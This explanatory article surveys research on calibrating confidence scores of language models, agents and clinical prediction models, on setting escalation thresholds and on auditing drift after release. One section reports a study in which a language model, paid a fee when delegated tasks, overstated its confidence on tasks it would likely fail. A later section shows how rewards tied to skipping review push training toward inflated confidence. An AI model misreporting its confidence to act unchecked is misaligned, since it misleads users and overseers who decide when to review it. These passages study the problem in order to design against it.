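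Falling confidence and agreement between models also failed as signals in these tests. Confidence fell during the work in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. For GPT, the fall had no clear relation to the outcome. For Claude, it was slightly larger in successful runs (46 points on average) than in failed ones (38 points). A rule that escalates when confidence drops would therefore interrupt good work too. Before the work, all three models gave the same forecast (success or failure) on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

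The pattern also appears on short tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested on 1,140 short Python problems overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the problems better than chance.

Matsnev found overconfidence in all five models tested on shopping, household and website tasks, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66 for GPT-5.1. Matsnev's main proposal is to ask the model for two numbers, one for whether the next action is right and one for whether the request leaves something out. The distinction matters because a reviewer can check a doubtful action, but only the user can supply a missing detail, such as which colour of shirt to buy. In tests where half of the requests had missing details, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete household requests but only about 10% of the incomplete shopping requests.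 Asking for the extra number also seemed to interfere slightly with the agents' work. Across all models and tasks, the success rate was 28.6% with a simple confidence question and 27.0% with the two-part version.

Training can help more than prompting. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small agent state its confidence at every step and rewarded it according to whether the whole task succeeded. On live household tasks, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the gain came from recognising, from the first step, which tasks were too hard. The agent still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such a score is useful for deciding at the outset which tasks to give to a person, but much less useful for deciding when to interrupt the agent.

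### Wrong estimates and wrong thresholds

Instructions often tell a model to act when it is sure and to ask a person otherwise, without requesting a numerical confidence. The model then supplies both the confidence and the threshold for acting, so if it asks too often or too rarely, either could be the cause.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju designed their experiments to separate the two. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where the models escalated 68% to 100% of the time regardless of what information they had.

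Each trial had two turns. The model first made its prediction, then saw it again and chose between implementing it and escalating. The method for inferring the threshold and the estimate has three steps:

1. Include a hint about accuracy in the first turn, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. Vary the accuracy and record how often the model escalates at each level.
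2. Fit a straight line to these escalation rates. The accuracy at which the line crosses 50% is the model's *implicit threshold*.
3. Remove the hint and record the escalation rate again. The accuracy that would have produced the same rate with a hint is the model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy.

The right-hand column uses the cost formula for the threshold to give the cost of an error at which each implicit threshold would be right.

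| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it, in reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the model is certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The thresholds for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two versions of the same product, differ by 38 percentage points.

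The implicit estimates were wrong in a different way. They averaged between 76% and 97% across the models, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The estimates exceeded actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but still escalated most of the time.

GPT-5-mini's average estimate was only 2 points off, but its worst estimates were 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition. If a mistake is as bad as 4 reviews, the model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. With an implicit threshold of 53%, it would act in that loan condition only if its true accuracy were above about 91%, but in that comment condition it would act if its accuracy were above about 26%. A team that had compared only the averages would have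 expected the same policy in both conditions, but the model would be far too cautious on the loans and would hardly ever escalate the comments.

The two faults can also hide each other. A model whose estimates are 20 points too high and whose threshold is 95% behaves as if it had accurate estimates and a threshold of 75%. If the team then corrects only the estimates, the model will escalate far too often. It is safer to have the model output a score and let ordinary software compare it with a threshold the team has chosen. The team can then check and correct the score separately from the threshold.

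The inference has weak points. It assumes that a model treats an accuracy figure in the prompt the same way it treats its own sense of its accuracy. Some models' escalation rates also went up and down as accuracy rose, which a straight line can't capture. And each estimate describes a whole condition, so it doesn't show how well the model ranks cases within that condition.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behaviour by prompting. They told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, let them reason longer, or did both. The table shows how often the models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

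| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when given both the costs and room to reason about them. GPT-5-mini improved with either one alone, perhaps because its reasoning can't be switched off completely.

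Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, did even better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The fine-tuned model made the right choice in at least 98.3% of trials on every dataset, including 100% on the films, which were not in its training examples.

This success depended on the hint, which told the model how accurate predictions of that kind are. The training taught the model to calculate with that figure but didn't improve its ability to judge its own accuracy. Without the hint, the share of right choices dropped to about 84%. The model did the same calculation with an accuracy it made up, usually between 75% and 85%. Whether an error is as bad as 50 reviews or only 2, the exact figure within that range doesn't change the choice, which is usually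 right. But if an error is as bad as 4 reviews, any figure in that range makes acting look at least as good as escalating, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. A team that already has reliable accuracy figures for each kind of case can do this calculation in a spreadsheet, and without those figures the fine-tuned model has no reliable basis for it.

### When the model gains from being used

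The errors described so far are unintentional, but a model could also have an incentive to overstate its confidence, because a high score lets it act. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The user can also do the task herself, which always works but takes effort. In the example below, a completed task is worth 10 to the user, the effort of doing it herself subtracts 5 from that value, and the fee is 2.

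| | User's payoff | Agent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She does the task herself | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 |
| She delegates and the agent succeeds | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 |
| She delegates and the agent fails | −2 | 2 |

Delegating a task to the agent is worth 10*p* − 2 to the user, where *p* is the agent's chance of success, and she should delegate when *p* is at least 0.70. The agent knows *p* exactly, and in this example it is 0.90 for easy tasks and 0.40 for hard ones. The agent reports either "high" or "low", and the game lasts two rounds. Some agents always report honestly and others report whatever earns them the most, and the user can't tell which kind she has.

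Honest reporting by everyone is not an equilibrium, because an agent could do better by changing its behaviour while the user keeps hers. If the user expects honesty, she delegates after every "high" report. An agent with a hard task can then report "high" and collect a fee it would otherwise miss. It will probably fail, but even honest agents fail on 10% of easy tasks, so she puts the failure down to bad luck. The agent therefore gains 2 by lying and faces no penalty.

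In the last round, a self-interested agent has no reputation left to protect, so it says "high" every time if the user acts on the report. Whether the user should act on it depends on what share of agents are honest. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and 60% of agents are honest. Of every 100 tasks, 50 easy ones and 20 hard ones come with a "high" report, and the agent succeeds on 76% of these 70, so delegating is worthwhile. If only 20% of agents are honest, 40 hard tasks come with a "high" report, the success rate falls to 68%, and the user does better to ignore the agent. In the first round, a self-interested agent may exaggerate less if one failure would cost it the next fee, but it never becomes fully honest.

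Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so that any false report had to come from the incentive. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. When this behaviour is applied to the two-round game, a trusting user loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. A user who knows exactly how the agent misreports still loses 71% as much as the trusting user does, because she can't tell hard tasks from easy ones when both get the same report.

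A second test used real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82.2% and its accuracy 72.6%, a gap of 9.6 points. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 19.2 points. Among answers with a confidence of 0.90 or more, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 74.0%. Average confidence was 28.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it. The incentive therefore made the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and raising or lowering all the scores afterwards can't undo that.

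These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that the agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds. They also assume that the user decides afresh each round and can't commit in advance to punishing overconfidence. A company that labels a few thousand cases is in a stronger position than this user, because it can measure how often high-confidence outputs fail and announce beforehand that it will recalibrate the score or drop the system. The experiments gave the model its payoffs, so they show how a model behaves when it has this incentive, but not how often deployed models have one. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on users' approval could unintentionally create a similar incentive.

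### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also set the incentive directly. Language models now learn much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether the model was certain or guessing, so it doesn't discourage confidence in wrong answers.

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best expected result for the true one. The Brier score is an example. If an answer is right with probability *p* and the model states *q*, the expected Brier score is

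*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

and lower is better. Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.70 gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 0.90 gives 0.25 and stating 1 gives 0.30.

Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between the stated number and the outcome. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.70 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 1 gives only 0.30, so the model does better by claiming certainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some published training methods use rewards that are not proper.

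Damani and colleagues reward the model with 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual probability of being right. The reward therefore doesn't favor certainly wrong answers with a stated confidence of 0, even though these are perfectly calibrated. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, can favor them. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

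They trained the same small Qwen model with the usual reward and with theirs.

| | Usual reward | With Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, questions like those in training | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| AUROC, same questions | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Expected calibration error, same questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, six other datasets | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Expected calibration error, six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

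The honest reward improved both ranking and calibration and hardly affected accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the confidence scores were still off by 21 points on average, so a team would have to check and recalibrate them for its own cases.

Later work mostly refines what the model learns from. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) samples several answers to each question and uses the share that are right to set the target for the model's stated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a separate confidence output instead of using a written number. Hathidara's agent also learned from the Brier score. In recorded shopping tasks, six scoring formulas gave it similar rankings, including the plain distance that rewards exaggeration. That comparison used AUROC, which doesn't change when scores are exaggerated but stay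 in the same order.

All of these methods score every training example, whatever confidence the model reports. The incentive to report confidence accurately can fail once the report also decides what happens to the case. Suppose a company trains its system further on live results, sends cases below a confidence of 0.90 to review, and scores only the cases that the system handled alone. Hathidara's version of the reward is 1 minus the squared error. If an output has a 70% chance of being right, the model gets no reward for reporting 0.70, because the case goes to review, but an average of 0.75 for reporting 0.90, so training favors overstating confidence. If the reward is instead just minus the squared error, an output with a 95% chance of being right gets an average reward of about -0.05 when the model reports 0.95, and 0 when a low report sends it to review, so training favors understating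 confidence. Adding 1 to every reward would make no difference if every case were scored, but here it changes the incentive from understating to overstating.

A stake in the decision has a similar effect. If the system earns a bonus *b* for each case that skips review, raising a report from *p* to 0.90 lowers its expected score by (0.90 − *p*)² but adds *b*. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, a bonus of only 0.04 is enough to make the system report the threshold value of 0.90 for every output with a true probability between 0.70 and 0.90. Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks quickly or without help would do the same, even without an explicit bonus.

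The recorded outcome can also depend on the confidence the model reports. If a reviewer corrects an output and the log records the case as a success, the model appears underconfident and learns to report higher confidence. To preserve the incentive for accurate reports, the developer has to score the model's own output, before any correction, on cases chosen without regard to its confidence, and leave the decision to review out of the reward.

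## Keeping the check valid after release

People record the right answer only for the cases they review, which scored below the confidence threshold. The unreviewed cases get no labels, though they need them because nobody catches their errors. The error rate among these cases could rise from 2% to 6% over a year without changing anything in the review log.

### Why existing labels mislead

A team can't safely assume that the pattern below the threshold continues above it. In the earlier example with three sets of 1,000 cases, the model was right on 48% of the outputs it scored 0.50 and 94% of those it scored 0.90. With a threshold of 0.98, people label only these two sets. A logistic recalibration model with *a* = −0.08 and a slope of 1.29 fits both percentages exactly. Extended to the top set, it predicts about 4 errors in 1,000 cases, but that set contains 32.

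Complaints can reveal errors in unreviewed cases, but only the errors that somebody notices. If customers notice one error in four, a true error rate of 2% looks like 0.5%. A group of customers who rarely complain will look well served no matter how many errors affect them.

Spot checks by staff have the opposite bias. Suppose 1,000 unreviewed outputs score 0.95 and 50 are wrong, so the score is exactly right. Staff pull out 100 that look odd and find 15 errors. In that sample, the score looks 10 points too high, and a team that recalibrated on it would start reviewing cases that don't need it.

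### Auditing a random sample

The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the unreviewed cases. Software draws the sample and records each case's chance of selection. Each sampled case gets a weight of one divided by that chance, so a case with a 1 in 30 chance stands for 30 cases. Reviewed cases get a weight of 1 because people label all of them. With these weights, the team can estimate the calibration intercept, slope and curve over the whole range of scores.

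By the earlier sample-size formula, estimating a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 audited cases, or 100 hours at two minutes each. A margin of one point takes about 750 cases.

Sampling cases from some score ranges more heavily than others can make better use of those hours. Suppose a system with a threshold of 0.90 leaves 100,000 cases unreviewed in a quarter. Of these, 10% score between 0.90 and 0.95 and have an error rate of 8%, 30% score between 0.95 and 0.99 and have an error rate of 3%, and 60% score above 0.99 and have an error rate of 0.5%. The overall error rate is 2%. The table compares four ways to audit these cases, with margins of error in percentage points.

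| Audit | Cases at 0.90–0.95 | Cases at 0.95–0.99 | Cases above 0.99 | Margin, all unreviewed cases | Margin, 0.90–0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same rate everywhere | 300 | 900 | 1,800 | 0.50 | 3.1 |
| Fewest cases for the overall rate | 503 | 949 | 784 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| Equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| Mostly near the threshold | 2,400 | 300 | 300 | 0.76 | 1.1 |

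If one error is as bad as 10 reviews, cases near the threshold should have an error rate below 10%. Sampling every confidence range at the same rate can't confirm this, because with an estimate of 8% and a margin of error of 3.1 points, the true rate could be above 10%. Sampling equal numbers from each range can confirm it, and gives a more precise overall error rate for the same work. Putting most of the effort near the threshold makes the overall estimate less precise.

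The weights are essential. If the audit sampled 1,000 cases from each of the three bands, it would find about 80, 30 and 5 errors. Without weights, that is 115 errors in 3,000 cases, or 3.8%. Applying the correct weights of 10, 30 and 60 gives 800 + 900 + 300 = 2,000 errors in 100,000 cases, or 2%.

Small groups increase the number of cases the team has to review. A group that makes up 1% of the unreviewed cases supplies only about 30 of a random sample of 3,000. Estimating an error rate of 5% in that group to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 cases, so the team has to add 430. Ten such groups would more than double the audit. The team can add fewer cases each quarter by combining several quarters for the small groups, although a sudden change will then take longer to show.

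Auditors make mistakes too, and their mistakes distort the measured error rate more when the system's errors are rare. Suppose the output is a yes-or-no answer, the system is wrong 2% of the time and the auditor is independently wrong 2% of the time. They will disagree on about 118 of 3,000 cases, but the system will be wrong in only about 59 of those, so the measured error rate will be almost double the true one. A panel can correct most of this error by settling the disagreements, which are few enough to review with little extra work. Auditors should also answer before they see the system's output, so that they don't just accept it.

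Audits can also alert a team when the error rate rises. A team that checks 1,000 random cases a month expects 20 errors if the error rate is 2%. If it investigates whenever it finds 30 or more, it will get a false alarm in about 2% of months. It will catch a rise to 4% in the first month about 95% of the time, but a rise to 3% only about half the time.

### When only the base rate changes

When an audit finds a change, the repair depends on what changed. The simplest case is the base-rate change described earlier, in which errors become more common and the odds of being right fall by the same factor at every score.

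If the overall error rate rises from 5% to 15%, the odds of being right fall from 19:1 to 5.67:1, a factor of 0.298. With the odds at every score reduced by that factor, a score of 0.90 now means a 73% chance of being right, 0.95 means 85% and 0.99 means 97%. Adding the natural logarithm of 0.298, or −1.21, to the log-odds of every score fully corrects the scores.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) studies this kind of change for categories, such as ill and healthy, and notes that you can update a model's probabilities directly using the ratio of new to old frequencies. You can sometimes estimate the new frequencies from unlabelled cases. Suppose a model used to flag 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and now flags 24% of all patients. If those two rates still hold, the share *b* who are ill satisfies 0.8*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*) = 0.24, so *b* is 20%. But unlabelled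 cases can't confirm that the rates still hold.

When an illness becomes more common, a model's "ill" labels become more likely to be right and its "not ill" labels less likely. If the share of ill patients rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of illness rise by a factor of 2.25. An "ill" label with a confidence of 0.80 becomes 90% likely to be right, while a "not ill" label with a confidence of 0.95 becomes only 89% likely to be right. Correcting both confidence scores with a single intercept would make one of them less accurate, because it would shift both in the same direction. The team should instead correct the predicted risk of illness and then convert it to a confidence.

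### When the mix of cases or the relationship changes

The mix of cases can also change. The program described earlier scored every form 0.90 but was right on 97% of typed forms and 83% of handwritten ones. If the handwritten share rises from 50% to 80%, overall accuracy falls to 85.8%, even though the program's accuracy on each kind of form is unchanged.

An intercept update would lower every score to 0.858. The average would be right again, so checking it would not reveal that the score is 11 points too low for typed forms. With a threshold of 0.90, people would review all 2,000 forms. Letting the program act alone on the 400 typed forms would save 400 reviews and leave 12 errors, which are as bad as 120 reviews.

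The relationship between inputs and outcomes can also change. A new treatment may make a symptom less dangerous, or a new type of fraud may look like an ordinary payment. Some scores are then too high and others too low, so the slope changes or errors appear in particular groups. An intercept update can correct the average without repairing either problem, so a team that checks only the average afterwards will miss them.

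You can't reliably tell which change has happened from the base rate alone. The first three models in the table come from *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017), and the last comes from Van Calster and colleagues (2019). The expected intercept is the change in the log-odds of the outcome.

| Outcome predicted | Share with the outcome, original and new patients | Intercept expected from the base rate | Measured intercept | Measured slope |
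| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious infection in feverish children | 13%, 11% | −0.2 | −0.18 | 0.96 |
| Slow-growing rather than dangerous prostate cancer | 20%, 49% | +1.4 | +2.58 | 1.01 |
| Death after brain injury | 24%, 34% | +0.5 | −0.01 | 1.25 |
| Blocked coronary arteries | 31%, 44% | +0.6 | −1.04 | 0.63 |

The rule works only for the children. For prostate cancer, it gives about half the correction needed. For brain injury, the model's average prediction had risen along with the death rate, so a correction would have created an error. The actual fault was in the slope. For coronary disease, the correction would have gone in the wrong direction.

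### Choosing an update

With new labels, a team can leave the score alone or choose one of the three repairs described earlier: a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or a full refit. Trying each one separately increases the risk of an unnecessary change. Vergouwe and colleagues therefore propose a fixed sequence of tests, each of which asks whether the refitted model fits the new data significantly better than a simpler alternative:

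1. Compare it with the original model. If it is no better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the original model with a new intercept. If it is no better, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the original model with a new intercept and slope. If it is no better, change only those two numbers. If it is better, use the refitted model.

For prostate cancer, with 278 new patients, the sequence ended with a change to the intercept only. A full refit would have overfitted, with an estimated slope of 0.86 on further patients. For brain injury, with 822 patients, the sequence ended with a full refit. When the researchers used much smaller samples, it usually ended with the original model or a smaller change.

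A statistically significant result may be too small to be useful. In data from 2,019 feverish children, the sequence also selected a full refit, which raised the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.77. Before making a large change, a team should check how many cases would cross the review threshold and whether those moves would reduce the total cost.

A team that buys a finished model usually can't refit it, but it can still use the same idea. Its most extensive update is then to recalibrate both the intercept and the slope, which it compares first with leaving the model unchanged and then with changing only the intercept.

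A team can check a model often without having to update it each time. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied the testing sequence at different intervals. Of 24 quarterly checks, 12 led to no update, 3 to a new intercept, 4 to a new intercept and slope, and 5 to a refit. Of 6 yearly checks, only 2 led to no update.

### How clinical models have drifted

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) tested seven models, built from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, on admissions from the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but increasingly overestimated that risk. The overestimation was associated with a fall in the rate of kidney injury from 7.7% to 6.2%, while differences between the models were associated with changes in how predictors related to the outcome.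 The study recommends responding to periods of rapid drift instead of updating only on a yearly or half-yearly schedule.

A changing mix of patients can add to the effect of a falling base rate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, but the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end, the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Going by these averages, correcting only for the lower death rate would have removed roughly half of the increase in overprediction.

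No type of model reliably avoids drift. In the kidney study, random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions. But the review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a slope of about 1 in later periods, while tree-based models had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in everyday use at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Each cell gives the value before release, in the first six months after release, and later.

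| System | AUROC | Slope | Intercept | Delay before the outcome is known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients getting worse on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 | 2–8 weeks |
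| Poor outcome, predicted from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 | 7–30 days |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration usually failed before ranking did. This fits the first two systems well. It fits the scan-based system less clearly, because that system's AUROC had already fallen by 0.03 in the first six months, when its calibration slope was still compatible with 1. Teams should therefore track both calibration and ranking.

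The base rate explains little of this drift. The share of patients with sepsis stayed between 6.4% and 7.0%, a range that could move the intercept by at most 0.1, but the intercept moved by 0.42. The falling slopes were more strongly associated with changes in missing inputs and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. In the ward and sepsis systems, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes.

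A team can see missing and late inputs without waiting for outcomes. The evidence linking them to errors is only a correlation from four systems, so they are better used to trigger an extra audit than to estimate the error rate.

In the US Veterans Health Administration, the CAN score predicts which of more than 5 million patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that the rate of hospitalization or death fell from 3.8% for scores calculated in 2016 to 3.0% for those from 2020, while the average prediction stayed at 3.7%. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the rate fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The change added an estimated 18,288 false positives.

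A lower base rate would produce most of that fall. Even if the score had separated the patients as well as before, the share would have dropped to about 15%. The recorded outcome may also have come to mean something different, because people may have avoided hospitals during the pandemic without being healthier.

### Updates and subgroups

An update for the whole population can affect groups differently. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations on veterans. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested the models every quarter until 2023. Software tracked each model's calibration curve and, when the error grew, used tests to choose an update. Over ten years, the mortality model needed two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

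The updates restored overall calibration, but they narrowed some gaps between groups, widened others and left some unchanged. For pneumonia, the original model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them shrank. Updating helped men more, so the gap remained. About 91% of the patients were men, so most of the data used for each update came from them.

A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean harm, since the updates to the pneumonia model also improved calibration for women, only by less. Davis and colleagues treat their results as exploratory, and measured gaps between groups rather than whether each group met the accuracy that a decision requires. When using a review policy, the team should repeat the check of unreviewed cases in every group after each update, even when the overall result looks good.

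### Moving to a new population

The updates so far need labels from the new population, but a multicalibrated score can sometimes stay calibrated without them. Suppose the team has already corrected the scores to 0.97 for typed forms and 0.83 for handwritten ones. If handwritten forms again rise from 50% to 80% of the total, the average score and the accuracy both fall to 0.858.

The general argument uses a weight *w* for each kind of case, which is its frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. Here *w* is 0.4 for typed forms and 1.6 for handwritten ones. The average error in the new population equals

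the average of *w* × (outcome − score) over the old population.

If *w* depends only on the groups that the team corrected, this average is zero, because the errors average zero within each group. This property is called *universal adaptability* because one score can serve many populations that nobody specified in advance. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a version that only requires the chosen class of functions to approximate *w* well. It also proves that calibration within groups carries over to some extent, so the benefit extends beyond the overall average.

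The guarantee fails if the population changes in a way that the groups don't capture. If photographs rise from 50% to 90% of both typed and handwritten forms, the average score stays at 0.90, but only 85.2% of readings will be right, given the earlier accuracy figures for scans and photographs. Groups that are rare today but may become common are therefore worth including, with enough labelled cases to correct their scores.

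The guarantee also assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If a new scanner lowers accuracy on handwritten forms from 83% to 75%, reweighting old cases can't reveal the drop. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad, the multicalibration tool they built at Meta, can make predictions worse after such a change, and that its safeguards may not prevent this.

Wu, Cui and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, try to cover some of these changes. They define groups by the inputs and the right answer together, and prove that multicalibration over such groups is equivalent to invariance, which means relying on relationships that stay the same across settings. Their algorithm corrects an existing model through a series of regressions, and it did better than other methods on real datasets whose populations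 had changed. These groups are useful for training a score but not for routing cases, because the right answer isn't known when a case is routed. The approach also can't help with changes that the chosen groups don't describe.

A new site therefore still needs its own labelled sample. For example, *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine treatment. On patients from a new location, the model's AUROC was still close to 0.90, but its calibration slope was 0.304 and it predicted about 1.6 times as many resistant cases as occurred.

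### What to record and report

All of these checks depend on records that a team can't reconstruct later. The table lists what to keep for each case.

| Record | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| The output and score as the system first produced them | A log of corrected outputs makes the system look better than it is |
| The versions of the model, the recalibration and the threshold | Results from one version may not apply to the next |
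| Whether the case was unreviewed, reviewed or audited, and its probability of an audit | Without the probability, the team can't weight the sample |
| Group attributes known at the time of the decision | Subgroup checks need them |
| The reviewer's answer, and whether the reviewer had seen the output | Agreement may reflect reliance on the system |
| The trusted answer, its source and its date | Some outcomes take weeks to appear |
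| Missing or late inputs | They can give an early warning |

The date matters because some errors take longer to come to light than others. If half of all errors are found within a week and the rest take two months, last week's error rate will always look too low. A team should compare months only after each has had the same amount of time for errors to be found.

Published guidance covers the evaluation of a model better than its later use. TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting prediction models, recommends reporting calibration, as Van Calster and colleagues note in their 2019 article. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues call four items essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the outcome. Kopanitsa credits TRIPOD-AI, the version for AI models, with making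 studies more transparent, but finds it gives little guidance on detecting decline in routine use, especially when labels are late, incomplete or affected by the model itself.

Researchers often omit basic calibration results. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* used PROBAST, a tool for judging the quality of prediction model studies, to assess seven models that predict how patients on peritoneal dialysis recover from an infection of the abdominal lining. None of the seven came with both a calibration slope and an intercept, and only one had an external test that met the review's strict definition. A buyer who receives a report like that will have to measure calibration locally before setting a threshold.
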